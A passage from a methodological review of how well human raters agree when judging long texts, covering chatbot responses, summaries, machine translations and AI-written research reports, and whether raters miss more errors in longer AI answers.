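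The closest evidence about how people read responses comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which collected three verdicts on each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which recorded what they read and for how long. Agreement was lower when raters spent longer reading and moved back and forth more between the question and the two responses, but higher when they reread a response.

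The researchers measured reading time per word, so this result is not evidence that longer texts reduce agreement. Slow reading and repeated movement between sections seem to be signs of a difficult choice, as de Langis and colleagues suggest. The responses were also short, averaging 130 to 142 words, and the study excluded the longest 10% of items to limit the burden on raters. Even at this length, raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. If they skip more as responses grow, their verdicts will increasingly be based on the opening paragraphs, and two raters who both stop early could still agree.

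*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about software code, reports results by answer length, but for agreement between a panel of people and a panel of language models. The correlation between the two panels' scores was 0.983 for answers under 100 words (about 54% of answers), 0.985 for 100 to 300 words (about 15%) and 0.919 for longer ones (about 31%).

These correlations also allow an estimate of the human panel's minimum reliability. If the two panels' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores can't exceed the square root of either panel's reliability. The human panel's reliability must therefore have been at least 0.84 (0.919 squared) for answers over 300 words, and at least 0.97 for shorter ones. Because these are minimums, the drop might come entirely from the language models. It could also arise because the long answers were more alike in quality. If the same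 surface cues raise both panels' scores, their errors are related and the minimums no longer hold. Still, the figures give no sign that a human panel's combined scores become unreliable just above 300 words.

The nearest result on differences in length is in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where researchers generated outputs that were meant to be better or worse. People preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, which is closer to a measure of accuracy than of agreement. After breaking this rate down by difference in word count, the researchers concluded that people may respond more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. The output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater who recognised quality and a rater who just picked the longer text would have given nearly the same verdicts.

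## Do raters agree less on longer summaries, stories and translations?

Researchers who evaluate summaries and translations have rarely compared agreement at several lengths. More often, they compare one score for a whole text with separate scores for its sentences or clauses. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of length, because someone who scores a whole text has more to read and also has to fit more into one number, and either could make raters disagree.

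### Summaries of several lengths

In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowdworkers compared pairs of automatic summaries and rated on a five-point scale which was closer to a human-written summary. The researchers found that people struggle to compare long summaries, such as their review summaries of 190 to 242 words. On average, 50.3% of judgements matched the majority verdict for summaries of student responses, 47.6% for reviews and 46.3% for news.

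All three figures are close to chance, even though they appear to decline. When five people pick at random from five options, on average 45.7% of their choices match the most common one, because each choice helps decide which is most common. The researchers use this figure as their baseline. They also report that 39 of the 160 workers failed a check for careless clicking, and not everyone faced a check. If many of the verdicts were random, agreement could not fall much as length increased. The lowest figure was also for news, although the researchers blamed the length of the reviews.

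Radev, Lam and colleagues, in *Evaluation challenges in large-scale document summarization*, give figures for summaries of five lengths. Three judges scored every sentence in 20 groups of related Hong Kong news articles from 0 (irrelevant) to 10 (essential). For each judge, the researchers then built an extract from the sentences that judge scored highest, up to a given share of the original text.

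| Length of the extract | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two judges' extracts | 19% | 25% | 38% | 47% | 58% |
| Kappa among the judges | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Overlap between a random extract and a judge's | 9% | 11% | 22% | 36% | 43% |

Kappa more than doubles as the extracts get longer, but the judges scored each sentence once, and the researchers lengthened the extracts by lowering the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would produce most of the rise with any two sets of scores that only partly agree. For example, if two judges' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.42, moving the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 40% raises kappa from about 0.16 to 0.27.

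The last row shows a similar effect on the measured accuracy of summarization systems, rather than on agreement among people. A program that picks sentences at random matches a judge's extract almost five times as well at a summary length of 40% as at 5%, even though it is no better at summarizing.

Radev and colleagues also used a measure that gives credit for choosing a different sentence of similar importance. On that measure, agreement among the judges rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for groups of articles. The average score of all possible extracts rose from 0.64 to 0.74, so the judges' lead over that average hardly changed. With a similar measure, *Centroid-based summarization of multiple documents* reports a drop in agreement for extracts of 20% to 30%. It suggests that a 10% extract is easier to produce because the few most important sentences are easy to identify.

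Agreement about which sentences matter can therefore rise, stay level or fall with length, depending on the texts and the statistic. The judges in these studies were choosing sentences for a summary, so the results may not apply to rating a finished summary. That task could still get harder as the summary grows.

### One score for a translated document

Castilho asked five professional translators to judge machine translations of English news articles into Brazilian Portuguese. They scored single sentences of about 20 words, shown in random order, and also gave whole documents a single score each. The documents averaged 316 words in one test set and 344 in the other.

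The translators rated adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation kept) and fluency on four-point scales. They also marked which of four types of error they found, and chose between the outputs of two translation systems, with ties allowed.

Translators 1 and 2 judged the first test set as sentences and the second as documents, while translators 3 and 4 did the reverse, so comparing sentences with documents within one test set would mean comparing different people. The table below instead compares each pair's judgments across the two test sets, because the sets were very similar in length and readability, but the two pairs of translators behaved quite differently. It gives kappa, with raw agreement in brackets.

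| | Translators 1 and 2: sentences | Translators 1 and 2: documents | Translators 3 and 4: sentences | Translators 3 and 4: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.13 (47%) | −0.06 (25%) | 0.34 (63%) | 0.01 (44%) |
| Fluency | 0.09 (53%) | 0.05 (47%) | 0.27 (57%) | 0.41 (56%) |
| Better translation | 0.36 (59%) | 0.19 (47%) | 0.29 (53%) | 0.22 (56%) |
| Types of error | 0.22 (50%) | 0.20 (33%) | 0.38 (56%) | 0.31 (53%) |
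| Any error at all | 0.28 (60%) | none (90%) | 0.49 (76%) | none (100%) |

In the first four rows, kappa is lower for documents in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is fluency for translators 3 and 4. Castilho suggests that fluency may be easier to judge with the surrounding text.

In the last row, raw agreement rises for both pairs and kappa has no useful value, because nearly every document of 15 sentences contains an error, as the arithmetic described earlier predicts. (The 90% may be too low. Castilho also writes that translators 1 and 2 disagreed about one document out of 32, which would make it 97%.)

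With only 32 documents, a kappa has a standard error of very roughly 0.15, so most of the individual differences in the table could be due to chance. They mostly point the same way, which is some evidence of a real pattern, but weaker evidence than if each row came from different people and documents.

One translator also had trouble with the work. Translator 1 told Castilho that he had been distracted during the pandemic and had left the software running in the middle of evaluations. His pair produced the only negative kappa in the table. Castilho brought in the fifth translator to repeat his tasks, but then calculated agreement among all three, so his verdicts still affect the result. (For those three, she reports a kappa of 0.88 on the fluency of single sentences. This figure must be wrong, because their raw agreement was 63% and kappa can't be that far above it.)

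Translators 3 and 4 had no such problem, but it isn't clear that they agreed less about documents. Their kappa for adequacy dropped from 0.34 for sentences to 0.01 for documents, but the correlation between their scores rose from 0.53 to 0.64 for adequacy and from 0.42 to 0.73 for fluency. They ranked the documents more similarly than the sentences, so the most likely explanation for the low kappa is that one of them was stricter. Unweighted kappa counts "most of the meaning" against "little of the meaning" as a complete disagreement, even if one translator always scores a step lower.

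### Why the translators disagreed

The translators' comments show that raters can notice the same errors and still score a text differently. A document about golf contained mistranslated sports terms. One translator said it kept "little" of the meaning, another said "most of it", and a third said "all of it", having seen "minor issues" but judged that the meaning survived. More careful reading would probably not have brought their scores closer, because they disagreed about how much a few bad terms should count against the whole text.

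Castilho suspects that this is a general problem with documents that mix very good, reasonable and poor sentences. Translators may find it hard to give such a mix a single score consistently. Between 61% and 64% of the adequacy scores for documents were "most of it", which can also lower kappa because it raises the agreement expected by chance.

Translators disagreed about single sentences for a different reason. In a sentence about football, the system had mistranslated "fired" and "box". One translator gave the translation the lowest score for adequacy, and two others gave it the highest, probably wrongly. Castilho thinks these two didn't realize that the sentence was about football, and one of them couldn't tell whether "Hazard" was a person's name.

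Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, calls this misevaluation. It could be common, because Castilho and colleagues had earlier surveyed 300 sentences and found that over a third needed more context to be translated. Two raters who both lack the context that would reveal an error will agree that the sentence is fine. This may explain some of the higher agreement on single sentences. If so, the translators' verdicts on documents could be more accurate even though the translators agree less.

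The translators may also have worked less carefully on documents. All but translator 1 spent about a quarter to two thirds as long on the documents as on a similar amount of text shown as single sentences, which comes to 3 to 10 minutes per document. Some of the difference must have come from entering 32 sets of scores instead of 500, so the timings alone don't show that anyone skimmed. But the translators found documents much more tiring, rating them 1.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for single sentences, on a scale from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not tiring at all). They were also slightly less confident that they had recognized all the problems in a document.

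### Scoring sentences with the whole text in view

Agreement on long texts could be low because of their length or because raters give the whole text a single score. If the single score is the cause, agreement should recover when raters see the whole document but score each sentence separately, whereas it should stay low if length is the cause. A second experiment in Castilho (2021), *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, comes close to testing this. Eight translators scored 513 sentences from 14 texts, including news, talks, product reviews and excerpts from novels. They saw each sentence either alone or with access to the full text, and nobody judged the same text both ways.

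The table gives kappa for both experiments, averaged over each experiment's two test sets.

| | First experiment: single sentences | First experiment: one score per document | Second experiment: single sentences | Second experiment: sentence scores with the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Fluency | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Better translation | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
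| Types of error | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The gap between sentences and documents shrinks from 0.26 to 0.02 for adequacy and disappears for choosing the better translation. The gap in raw agreement on adequacy also shrinks, from about 20 percentage points to 7 or 8. This happened even though the translators had more surrounding text to deal with in the second experiment, where texts had more than twice as many sentences on average (37 against 16). The fall in agreement on adequacy in the first experiment seems to come mainly from asking for one score.

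Some of the recovery may have other causes, because the two experiments used different texts and different numbers of translators, and only the first is known to have had a distracted translator. The translators in the second experiment also gave every text an overall score. Comparing the overall scores with the sentence scores would be a better test, because the translators and texts would be the same, but Castilho was still processing the overall scores when the report appeared.

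The translators agreed less on whether a sentence contained any error when they saw the full text, with a kappa of 0.19 compared with 0.28 for single sentences. Yet they found errors easier to spot with the full text, rating the task 5.1 with it and 4.5 without it on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 6 (very easy). Context may reveal problems that only some translators notice, which would lower agreement while raising accuracy, but the experiment had no reference labels to check this.

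In the second experiment, the translators also found sentences with the full text less tiring than isolated ones (4.6 against 3.8 on the same scale as before), whereas whole documents had been more tiring in the first. Reading 37 related sentences in order may be less work than reading 37 unrelated ones. In the first experiment, the translators may have been tired by having to hold a whole document in mind until they could score it.

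### Clause-by-clause verdicts on summaries

The best-known evidence on long summaries comes from *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). *LONGEVAL* first surveyed 162 papers that had tested summarization systems on datasets whose summaries average at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and 17 had people evaluate only short summaries, so 73% had no human judgements of long ones.

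In 37 of the other 44 papers, raters judged the summary as a whole, and in six they judged smaller units separately. Although 33 papers used several raters per summary, only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, and two released the raw judgements. In 20 papers, the researchers complained that evaluation was difficult, slow or expensive, mainly because the summaries and their sources were long.

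Krishna and colleagues then ran an experiment on 120 summaries from two datasets. SQuALITY contains summaries of science fiction stories, averaging 227 words for stories of about 5,200 words. PubMed contains summaries of biomedical articles, averaging 205 words for articles of about 3,100. Raters judged whether the summaries were faithful, meaning that the source states or clearly implies everything in the summary.

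Three raters gave each summary a single rating, and three raters gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of its clauses. Under the clause-level method, a rater's faithfulness score for a summary is the share of clauses they accepted. For both methods, the researchers put the scores on a 100-point scale and calculated the standard deviation among the three raters of each summary.

| | One rating per summary | Averaged clause verdicts |
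|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 points | 6.8 points |
| PubMed | 11.8 points | 7.3 points |
| PubMed, with less copying | 11.7 points | 9.3 points |

For the last row, the researchers stopped the summarization systems from copying any six consecutive words from the article, and verdicts on clauses then varied more. Raters can check a copied clause by finding it in the article, but they have to interpret a reworded one, and two people may interpret it differently whatever the summary's length.

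Krishna and colleagues recommend clause-level verdicts because they increase agreement among raters, and agreement is clearly higher with them in the table. It is harder to say how much of the increase reflects better judgement, because an average of many verdicts varies less than a single rating whether or not the verdicts are good.

### How much of the improvement comes from averaging?

Consider three raters who don't read the summary at all. Each accepts 90% of its clauses, chosen at random. If the summary has 20 clauses, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is close to the SQuALITY result. If they accept 70% at random, it is about 10 points, which is still lower than the spread of the single ratings in both datasets. (Twenty is a reasonable guess, since the researchers estimate two or three clauses for a summary of 24 words.)

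The rating scales also exaggerate the difference. The PubMed raters who judged whole summaries used a five-point scale. If those points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each step is worth 25. When two raters agree and the third is one step away, the standard deviation is 11.8, the same as the average reported for PubMed. So the whole-summary ratings could vary this much even if raters never differed by more than one step.

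The single ratings for SQuALITY came from an earlier study that used a scale from 1 to 100, which gives people much more room to differ in how they use the numbers. The raters in that study were professional copywriters and editors who had helped create the dataset. The clause verdicts came from a different group with experience in English, creative writing or education. The fall from 18.5 to 6.8 points therefore reflects changes in the scale and the raters as well as in what they judged.

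When each rater judged only a random half of the clauses, the summaries were still ranked much as they were with the full set, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of similarity between rankings) of up to 0.89. But the standard deviation among raters grew by 30% to 40%. If the errors in individual verdicts were unrelated, halving the number of verdicts would increase the standard deviation by at least 41%, so much of the agreement among raters' scores appears to come from averaging over many verdicts.

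When PubMed raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, their ratings varied more than those of raters who gave one rating for the whole summary. Clause-level judging thus loses its advantage when only a few clauses are averaged.

The clause verdicts weren't random, though. In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues changed a clause in each of 50 human-written summaries of stories so that it contradicted the source, and mixed these with 50 unchanged ones. Raters judged the clauses correctly 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, both much higher than guessing would produce.

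The researchers also calculated how human scores correlate with those of automatic metrics. These correlations don't change when all the scores are squeezed into a narrower range. For PubMed, the uncertainty interval around the correlation was, on average, 0.35 wide with single ratings and 0.15 wide with clause verdicts. Raters who judged clauses were therefore more consistent about which summaries were better, and the gain isn't just an effect of the scale.

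This doesn't mean they were more accurate. The test with planted errors measured accuracy only on clauses, so there is no accuracy figure for single ratings to compare with the 93%. The test was also probably easier than judging a real summary, because a planted contradiction is a definite error, while raters may reasonably disagree about whether a vague clause goes beyond its source.

The same test shows that much of a rater's work is reading the source. Without help, raters took 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but the median over all clauses was 41 seconds. They were learning the story as they went, and almost all raters who answered a questionnaire said that reading the whole source was necessary. Highlighting the relevant passages made the first clauses faster to judge, but accuracy was almost unchanged (92% with highlights, 93% without) and kappa was slightly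 lower. The last clauses of a long summary may be the easiest to judge, if the rater is still patient enough to judge them carefully.

### What this means for length

The results from Castilho and from Krishna and colleagues show that, on texts of a few hundred words, people who give a single score often agree less than people who judge parts. A single score may well become harder to agree on as a text grows, because there are more strengths and weaknesses to weigh. But neither of them tested this prediction by having raters give single scores to texts of, say, 200 and 2,000 words.

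How researchers ask for ratings makes a large difference to how much raters disagree, even when the texts are of similar length. SQuALITY and PubMed summaries differ by only about 20 words on average, but the spread of single ratings differed by almost 7 points, probably in large part because one scale had 100 points and the other had five. A researcher who found more disagreement on reports than on paragraphs would have to rule out a difference in how the ratings were collected before attributing the disagreement to length.

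In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, single ratings and clause verdicts ranked the systems in the same order, with the human-written summaries first for SQuALITY. Averaging over many summaries removed much of the noise in the single ratings, so they are often good enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better and has enough texts. But training uses verdicts on individual outputs, where a difference of 18 points between raters may be larger than the difference between the outputs.

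## How well do experts agree on multi-page research reports?

In most published studies, two experts who compare the same pair of AI-written research reports agree between 55% and 71% of the time. Much of that variation seems to come from how researchers choose the pairs and count ties, so it is weak evidence of how length affects agreement.

The lowest figure, 55.0%, comes from Hwang and colleagues. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge answers to 200 real computer science questions. For each question, two experts read the same three reports, drawn from three of six systems, and each awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. The researchers then split each ranking into three pairwise preferences, which gave 600 pairs of reports with two verdicts each.

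Experts could give three verdicts on a pair of reports (either one is better, or they tie), so 55.0% agreement is further above chance than it would be with two verdicts. But chance agreement with three verdicts is still at least one third, so Fleiss' kappa for these experts is at most about 0.33.

### How ties change the figure

Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. They write that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right. Experts disagreed on 45% of the pairs, so even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, raising agreement from 55% to 77.5%.

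They may instead have given full credit when one expert called a tie and the other preferred one report. If so, the experts chose opposite winners in 17.1% of pairs and split between a tie and a preference in 27.9%, and giving those splits half credit would put agreement at 69%. Or they may have left the splits out, in which case the experts chose opposite winners in about 11% of pairs, and half credit would put agreement at about 72%. On both readings, most disagreements were about whether either report was better.

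Half credit is also what we would expect if the experts had to choose and picked at random when undecided. The result would be slightly lower, because they would then agree on only half of the pairs they had both called a tie. With a forced choice, these experts might therefore have agreed on roughly 65% to 70% of these pairs.

### How similar systems change the figure

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, which they chose using the experts' overall ranking. The last column shows how often an automated judge, a language model that scored the reports, matched the experts' preferences.

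| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement between automated judge and experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| The best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| One high, one middling, one low | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts agreed on 73.1% of pairs when one report came from the best system and the other from the worst, but on only 55.3% when both came from the top two. The questions, the pool of experts and the rule for ties were the same, so a large part of the difference probably comes from how easy the reports were to tell apart. (Elicit has its own row because the experts ranked its reports lower than the automated judge did, possibly because the researchers had reformatted them.)

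The size of the effect is uncertain. If the researchers sampled the six systems evenly, each pair of systems appeared only about 40 times, and 73.1% has a standard error of about 7 points. The 18-point gap would then be less than twice its own standard error. The method also produces some of the effect, because two systems can end up far apart in the overall ranking only if the experts tended to agree about them.

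Still, regardless of length, raters will probably agree less in a study of reports from only strong systems than in a study of paragraphs that includes weak systems.

### What experts look for in a report

For a smaller set of questions, the experts judged specific qualities before they ranked the reports. They flagged irrelevant paragraphs, rated on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. These steps raised the time needed to evaluate three reports to 90 minutes.

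Only one expert judged each of these pairs, so the data can't show how well experts agree about relevance or citations. The data do suggest that experts disagree about overall quality because they weigh these criteria differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. No expert contributed more than ten questions, so these individual patterns are rough, but they resemble the split between accuracy and ease of understanding among experts who judged paragraphs.

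An overall preference is also a poor guide to any single quality. On questions near the experts' own fields, the automated judge's coverage score matched their overall preference in 25.0% of pairs, but their coverage ratings in 58.3%.

When checking citations, the experts chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the automated judge, a problem that does depend on length. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 15 specialists a fixed set of 80 claims. The automated judge and the specialists gave the same verdict on 75% of individual citations, but when they decided whether a claim had full support, they matched in 69% of cases. The experts who chose their own claims had agreed with the judge on 50% to 63% of pairs, but those figures compare whole reports, so they aren't strictly comparable with the follow-up results.

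Two human raters would have the same problem. Suppose each checks eight claims at random. In an answer with 20 claims, they will almost certainly check at least one of the same claims. In a report with 100 claims, there is a 50% chance that they have none in common. Experts who look for the most important claims will overlap more, but the longer the report, the more likely they are to base their verdicts on different evidence.

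### Does deeper expertise help?

Hwang and colleagues tested two levels of expertise. In the "near-expert" condition, four computer scientists picked questions within or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the answers.

The automated judge matched the overall preferences of near-experts in 65.0% of 60 pairs and those of deep experts in 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. The evidence for this is weak, because the samples are small and the gap between the two rates is slightly smaller than its standard error. The questions and one of the systems also differed between the conditions. Each pair had only one rater, so the experiment doesn't show whether two deep experts would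 agree with each other more than two near-experts would.

In a follow-up, experts reviewed disagreements with the automated judge and insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise, they either changed their verdict or called the difference subjective. The follow-up covered 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant, taken from 20 questions on which the experts and the judge had disagreed most. The experts saw the judge's reasons where it had given any. Near-experts changed their verdict more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective, and this contrast is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004).

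Some of the experts who switched may have been persuaded by a plausible but incorrect explanation. But if experts don't stand by most of their contested verdicts on single passages, we should expect some disagreement between two experts on a whole report. More expertise may not remove it, because specialists have more specific expectations, and these may differ between specialists.

### Agreement in other studies of reports

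Three other research groups measured agreement in different ways. In *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts scored reports by four systems on 50 Chinese-language tasks. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), experts compared reports that draw on images as well as text. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts gave their preferences on 5,651 pairs of Chinese and English reports.

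The figures and system counts in the last three rows come from a summary by Hwang and colleagues, and dashes mark details that the summary doesn't include.

| Study | Agreement | Systems | Experts per item | Ties and choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | 6 | 2 | A tie against a preference counts as disagreement |
| Du and colleagues | 68.4% | 4 | 3 | Experts scored each report |
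| Huang, Zhong and colleagues | 69.8% | 25 | 3 | Pairs chosen to avoid trivial comparisons |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% (Fleiss' kappa 0.43) | Several | 3 | No ties; only the two best reports per question |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 3 | — | — |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 3 | — | — |
| DeepResearchGym | Cohen's kappa 0.87 | 7 | — | — |

ResearchQA's figure is raw agreement and DeepResearchGym's is kappa, so they can't be compared directly. If two verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. ResearchQA's 84% would then correspond to a kappa of 0.68, and DeepResearchGym's kappa of 0.87 to a raw agreement of about 94%. Hwang and colleagues' explanation that agreement is higher with fewer and more distinct systems could account for ResearchQA's result, since it compared three. It is less clear why agreement was so much higher in DeepResearchGym, which compared seven, unless those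 seven differed greatly in quality.

Agreement also varies by topic. In Lv and colleagues' dataset, kappa is 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, although the same pool of experts worked under the same rules on all of them. Agreement in a study with mostly legal questions could therefore differ by 7 or 8 percentage points from agreement in a study with mostly art questions because of topic alone.

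The table has no column for length. Du and colleagues say that a report can run to dozens of pages, but for most of the studies, reading time is the best available substitute. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes, but their experts spent about an hour and a half on four reports, or roughly 22 minutes each. Hwang and colleagues' experts spent about 15 minutes per report. Lv and colleagues encouraged their experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair of reports, or less than 8 minutes per report.

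So the experts with the least time per report had the highest agreement of the three. Lv and colleagues also told them to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side. At 250 words a minute, a person can do that in 15 minutes only if each report has fewer than about 950 words. Either many of these reports were much shorter than dozens of pages, or the experts skimmed. For these reasons, arranging the studies by length wouldn't show how length affects agreement, even if all the lengths were known.

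### How researchers remove disagreement

Published agreement figures often come from raters and items that researchers have already selected. Lv and colleagues admitted only experts who matched at least 80% of the researchers' own verdicts on 20 practice pairs of reports. They kept testing the experts with hidden practice pairs, reviewed any batch with a kappa below 0.4, and sent pairs back for new verdicts when experts reported low confidence. They also dropped any pair that still had no majority after a fourth expert judged it. When a report was better in one way and worse in another, the experts followed a fixed order of priorities, with relevance to the question first and coherence last.

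These rules should all raise agreement. Some probably improve the verdicts, but others may only teach experts to weigh qualities as the researchers do. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations before the experts saw them, which should lower agreement because the remaining pairs were harder to tell apart.

Du and colleagues filtered whole tasks, but only for two of their statistics. For each task, three experts scored the same four reports, and the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation as

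ICC = (B − W) / (B + 2W)

where B is the mean square between reports and W the mean square within them. B is large when the reports have different average scores, and W is large when experts give the same report different scores. In 13 of the 50 tasks, W was larger than B and the correlation was negative. Du and colleagues left these tasks out when they calculated how well an automated judge's scores correlate with the experts' scores within a task. The 68.4% in the table doesn't depend on this filter.

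A negative one-way intraclass correlation doesn't always mean that experts ranked the reports differently. Suppose three experts score the same four reports. The first gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the third gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10. Their rankings are identical, but the correlation is −0.17 because they differ so much in strictness.

The filter also keeps some tasks on which the experts agreed only by luck. If all the scores were random and followed a bell curve, the correlation would be negative in about 56% of tasks, and the other 22 of the 50 would pass. In fact 37 passed, about as many as one would expect if a single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.3. The average of three such experts' scores would have a reliability of 0.56. This is a rough estimate from one count, but it suggests that a single expert's score on a typical task depends more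 on the expert than on the report.

### What a majority vote hides

Researchers usually combine several experts' verdicts into one label, which doesn't show how divided the experts were. In *ReportLogic*, three experts independently judge the logic of two reports, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) call this "adjudication", but unlike the experts in *DeepFact*, these three don't go back over the evidence and revise their verdicts.

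In *ReportLogic*, a language model writes a guide to each pair of reports before the experts vote. The guide lists questions to ask and points to the passages that matter. This guidance should raise agreement on long reports because the experts all inspect the same passages, but it could also lead all three to overlook a flaw that the guide doesn't point to.

In Lv and colleagues' data, the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so roughly four labels in ten had a dissenting expert. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. Whether it is depends on why the experts disagreed, and there are two extreme possibilities:

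- **Every pair has a better report, and experts sometimes miss it.** Each expert is right about 83% of the time, independently of the others, and the majority is right about 92% of the time. An automated judge as accurate as one expert would match the majority on about 78% of pairs, and a better one could match it more often.
- **Some pairs are toss-ups.** All experts agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. On the toss-ups, nothing can predict the majority better than a coin, so the limit really is 71.4%.

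Both explanations give 71.4% agreement and unanimous verdicts on 57% of pairs, so the published figures don't show which is right. Having more experts judge each pair could show this, because ten experts would split about evenly on a toss-up, but about eight of them would choose the better report if there were one.

The distinction also affects how to read claims that an automated judge is as good as an expert. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, the automated judge matched the majority of three experts on 73.5% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 69.8%. This doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than an expert, because a judge exactly as accurate as one expert would have matched the majority about 76% of the time, assuming ties were rare and one report in each pair was better.

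### Are reports harder to agree on than paragraphs?

Lv and colleagues' reports are most comparable to the paragraph-length answers that Xu and colleagues gave to experts. In both studies, experts had to choose between two texts without a reference answer. In the two fields where Xu and colleagues had three experts, the experts were unanimous on 28 of 40 pairs (70%), compared with 57.8% for the reports. With only 40 pairs, the 70% figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

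The gap in agreement between paragraphs and reports is smaller when the subjects are similar. Kappa was 0.50 for physics paragraphs, 0.52 for biology paragraphs and 0.48 for reports on science and technology. Even these figures aren't fully comparable. The reports in Lv and colleagues' study were close in quality and the experts didn't always know the topic well, which should have lowered agreement, but the training and the order of priorities should have raised it.

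When raters can call a tie, whether they agree more about reports or about short answers depends on which study of short answers is used for comparison. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed about reports 55% of the time, while the doctors agreed about very short medical answers 48% of the time across all criteria, although the doctors had four options instead of three. But the experts' kappa was at most 0.33, about half of what raters reached on 245-word answers with a reference text to guide them.

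The like-for-like figures are therefore consistent with a modest drop in agreement from paragraphs to reports, or with no drop, but they don't suggest a large drop. Lv and colleagues' dataset is large enough to compare short and long reports directly. Its kappa has a margin of error of 0.016, so if the pairs were sorted by length into five equal groups, each group's kappa would have a margin of about 0.036. A fall of 0.1 from the shortest reports to the longest would be easy to detect if topics and gaps in quality were similar across the groups.

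## Do people miss more errors as the text grows?

Testing whether raters miss more errors in longer texts requires texts whose errors are already known, because agreement figures don't measure missed errors. Studies of this kind give fairly good evidence that longer AI answers contain more errors, so a rater who catches the same share of them will miss more in total. The studies don't establish that raters catch a smaller share in longer answers.

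### Longer answers contain more errors

For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker then split each answer into single facts and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then through a Google search if it found none.

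In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The researchers used the biographies to test three possible causes:

- **Early errors lead to later ones.** They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing a birth date, and let the model continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of facts had support, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.
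- **The model loses accuracy as the text before it grows.** They had the model write 200 words about a person's career after a section on another topic, which ranged from about 100 to 450 words. The share of supported facts in the career section stayed between 92% and 93%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. The shorter sections had 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more supported facts.

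Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the third cause explains most of the decline. A short biography can be limited to well-known facts, but a longer one has to include details the model has learned less reliably. The evidence for this is indirect, since the researchers couldn't inspect what the model had learned.

Errors by the automated checker may also explain some of the four-point decline in the biographies. The checker disagreed with the majority verdict of three people on 10.7% of 786 facts, which is more than the decline. Its errors would contribute to the decline if they were more common in longer biographies, and they may be, because longer biographies probably contain more obscure facts. A single search is more likely to find no support for an obscure fact, even if it is true.

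Most of the increase in errors comes from having more text. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one. Its error rate is 1.7 times as high, so it has almost nine times as many errors.

A rater can then miss more errors while seeming to do better. Suppose a 100-word biography has 20 facts and a 500-word one has 100, with the error rates that Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose a rater finds 60% of the errors in the short text but 40% in the long one, and never flags a correct fact.

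| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present, on average | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| Share of errors found | 60% | 40% |
| Errors found | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Errors missed | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Correct verdicts on whether the text contains an error | 81% | 98% |

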